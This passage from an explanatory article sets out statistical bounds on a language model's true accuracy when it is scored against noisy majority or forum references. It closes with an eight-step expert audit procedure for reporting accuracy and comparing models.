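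With only a few people, the approximate ceiling can be slightly too low. Suppose three people are right 90, 90 and 60 percent of the time, independently, and never give the same wrong answer. On average, a pair agrees 63 percent of the time, which gives a ceiling of 79.4 percent, slightly below their average accuracy of 80 percent.

The second theorem provides the floor:

share of answers on which the model matches the reference ≤ the model's true accuracy.

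The reference here is usually the majority answer. The theorem assumes that when the reference is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The bias formula gives the same result, since the measured score cannot exceed true accuracy when *s* is at least *c*.

A model that matches the majority 83 percent of the time therefore exceeds the approximate ceiling of 80 percent but not the strict ceiling of 87 percent. A researcher would also need more than 5,000 questions, by the paper's confidence calculation, to be 95 percent sure that the gap between 83 and 80 was not due to chance.

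If the model repeats the crowd's errors, the second theorem's assumption fails and the 83 percent is no longer a floor. Suppose the majority is wrong on 20 percent of questions, and on those questions the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time. A measured score of 83 percent then corresponds to a true accuracy of 77 percent, which is below even the approximate ceiling. The first theorem is safer because mistakes that people share raise their agreement, which raises the ceiling and makes it harder for a model to pass.

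Xu, Walder and Xu checked both assumptions on two simple tasks, in which people and models identified the most common colour or shape in a picture. The assumptions held, but the models had learned from computer-generated pictures and had little chance to pick up the annotators' mistakes. They then applied the bounds to language tasks. One model matched the majority on 91.9 percent of 10,000 sentence pairs, above both the approximate ceiling of 87.9 percent and the strict one of 90.4 percent. The second assumption is less secure for such models because they usually train on answers from the same group of annotators. Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers to check it.

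### A procedure for a forum-based test

A researcher who wants to report true accuracy could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose questions that have a right answer.** Set aside questions of opinion and report how many there were. Where the answer depends on a software version, country or date, add that information to the question.

2. **Draw the audit at random, before looking at the scores.** To place a model's accuracy within about 5 points either way, experts need to check roughly 110 answers if the model is right 92 percent of the time, 250 if it is right 80 percent of the time and 380 if it is right half the time. References flagged as suspicious are worth checking too, but in a separate sample. In Crayton's study, the scorer was right about 67 percent of the answers it flagged under one prompt in a sample chosen for difficulty, and 96 percent in a balanced sample.

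3. **Establish the correct answer before marking anything.** Two experts should answer each audited question without seeing the forum reply, and a third should settle disagreements. They can then mark the forum reply and every model's answer without knowing who wrote which. At the $3.25 that Xu, Song and colleagues paid for a specialist's opinion on an ELI5 question, two opinions on each of 200 questions would cost $1,300. Marking several answers to each question would add to this.

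4. **Report the errors separately for each model.** The report should give the reference error rate and each model's sensitivity, specificity and *J*. It should also show how often each model corrected a wrong reference and how often it repeated one. With 200 audited questions and a reference error rate of 20 percent, only about 40 questions would inform those last two figures, so they need intervals as well.

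5. **Estimate each model's accuracy from its own audited answers.** PPI++ is the best default, published next to the measured score and the result from the audit alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction is worth using only with good evidence that the error rates transfer.

6. **Compare models on the same audited questions.** To get an interval for the gap, a computer can repeatedly redraw the questions at random, keeping all the models' answers to a question together, and recalculate the gap each time. If the interval includes zero, the test has not shown which model is better.

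7. **Test how much depends on the experts.** The researcher can count how many verdicts would have to change to erase a model's lead. In one of Crayton's comparisons, changing 7 of 600 labels would have erased a difference of 2.3 points, while the two AI raters disagreed on almost 5 percent of all labels.

8. **Mark new models' answers afresh.** The experts' correct answers can be reused until they go out of date, which makes later audits cheaper, but the old sensitivity and specificity cannot. The audited questions should stay private so that new models don't learn the answers in training.

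A researcher who can't afford an audit can still publish the measured score, but should call it agreement with the forum rather than accuracy.
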